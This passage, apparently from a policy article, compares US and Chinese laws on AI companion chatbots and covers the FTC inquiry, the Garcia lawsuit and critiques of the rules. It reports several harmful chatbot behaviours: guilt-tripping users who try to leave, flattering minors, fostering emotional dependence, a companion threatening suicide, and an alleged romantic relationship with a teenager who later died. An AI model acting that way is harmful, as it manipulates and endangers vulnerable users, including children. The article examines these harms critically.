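New York's first companion law is narrower. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* counts a system as a companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It may not apply if the woman brings her fears to a general-purpose chatbot that only answers what she asks.

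China's Interim Measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, anti-addiction measures and extra protection for minors and older users among the requirements. A December 2025 draft described some of these duties in more detail, so the table marks which details come from it.

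| | California (SB 243) | New York (first law) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | July 15, 2026 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Required in the draft |
| Breaks | Reminder every three hours, for known minors only | None | Alert after two hours in the draft |
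| Crisis response | Protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referral to a crisis service | Detection of suicidal statements, with referral to a crisis service | Escalation to a human in the draft |
| Emotional dependence | No duty | No duty | Anti-addiction measures |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Government regulators |

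Neither US law would help the woman much. If she asks about her boyfriend for 20 minutes every night, she never reaches the three-hour mark, and California doesn't require break reminders for adults like her. She could sue under SB 243 only if a violation had injured her, and baseless reassurance doesn't violate any of its provisions. An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the enacted law doesn't ban them.

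New York's notices remind users that they are talking to an AI. State lawmaker Alex Bores argued that this interrupts the process of developing feelings for it, as reported in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of what she is talking to. But it doesn't address a fear of losing a boyfriend, and users who know that a companion is software can still react strongly to it, as did the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion threatened to kill itself.

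China's rules come closest to addressing the exploitation of attachment insecurities. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* describes them as targeting emotional dependence itself, separately from what the chatbot says. The draft required systems to detect emotional distress or dependence and intervene, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which predicted that companies would find these duties extremely difficult to implement. This prediction is plausible, since the models Nguyen and colleagues tested missed the only example of compulsive return in their data.

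Even so, China's special protections depend mostly on age. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the legal scholars Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), argues that the rules identify vulnerable groups too crudely and proposes adding mental state as a criterion. That could protect more anxious adults, but companies would have to assess users' mental states to apply it.

### Stricter rules for minors from 2027

Two laws signed in autumn 2026 go much further, though only for users under 18. California's SB 1119 will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It also bars chatbots from asking for purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, companies must turn off push notifications and most long-term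 memory for children, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day.

These duties start on July 1, 2027. The same law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors but gives no start date for that deletion, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most California laws do. For the six months in between, California would apparently not require break reminders for anyone.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including general-purpose ones. It bans emotional appeals, flattery, sycophancy and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with a minor. A chatbot that said "Please don't leave, I need you!" would clearly break the law. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained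 on unlawfully obtained data.

Both laws could also affect adults. Under SB 1119, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone most of the protections meant for children. New York allows the banned features only for users the company has verified are adults. The woman would therefore get a less clingy companion if the company didn't check her age, and could lose that protection by proving she is 30.

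### The FTC inquiry and the Garcia case

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm, particularly to children and teenagers, and how they use what people tell their chatbots. The answers could show whether a company knew that clingy replies were profitable, something outside researchers can rarely find out.

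The FTC issued its orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving one is not evidence of wrongdoing. The agency does not seem to have published any findings from the inquiry.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company designed its chatbots in a way that made him dependent on them, and that one drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship.

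In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to go ahead. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot had made him dependent or caused his death. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

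In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. A settlement leaves the facts and the free speech question undecided. Even a finding that the chatbot had made him dependent would not have shown targeting.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

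### Objections to the laws

Critics say some of the new rules are too vague. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's second law. The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. It also bans unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a 17-year-old asks whether her boyfriend loves her, the supportive reply "I can't tell you how he feels. What would help you get through tonight?" might break that rule.

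Another provision bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would prevent it from exploiting an old confession, but also from recognizing that the minor asked the same question the day before. New York's attorney general can issue more detailed regulations, which could resolve some of these problems. Rules about specific acts, such as California's rule against discouraging breaks, are easier to follow and test.

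The free speech objection is stronger in the United States than elsewhere. A ban on flattery restricts speech based on its content, and US courts are usually suspicious of such laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The federal government has also created a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Supporters can reply that the laws regulate product design. Conway's ruling gives this argument some support, but it came early in a case that ended before the question was resolved.

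Some objections concern cost. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, argued that SB 1119 would burden startups disproportionately, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its audits until 2032, but not from its other duties. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. A large company can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

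For adults, the harder objections to these laws are about autonomy and the loss of useful support. A woman may know exactly what a devoted, jealous companion chatbot is and still want one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Bores defended New York's second law by pointing to teenagers' deaths. That argument doesn't justify deciding for adults which companions they can use.

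Broad rules can also take away companions that people value. Just Security reports that on the day China's rules took effect, the country's two largest AI platforms shut down custom personas that millions of users had built relationships with. The platforms had given ten days' notice. For someone who fears abandonment, losing a companion this way could be worse than the clinginess the rules were meant to prevent.

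A narrower law could avoid much of this by prohibiting companion chatbots from making users feel guilty or feigning distress when users try to leave. Adults could still keep their companions, talk to them all night and ask them to be affectionate. The law could also let users who like being begged to stay turn that behavior on. It would not stop a chatbot from assuring a user, each time she asks, that her boyfriend loves her.
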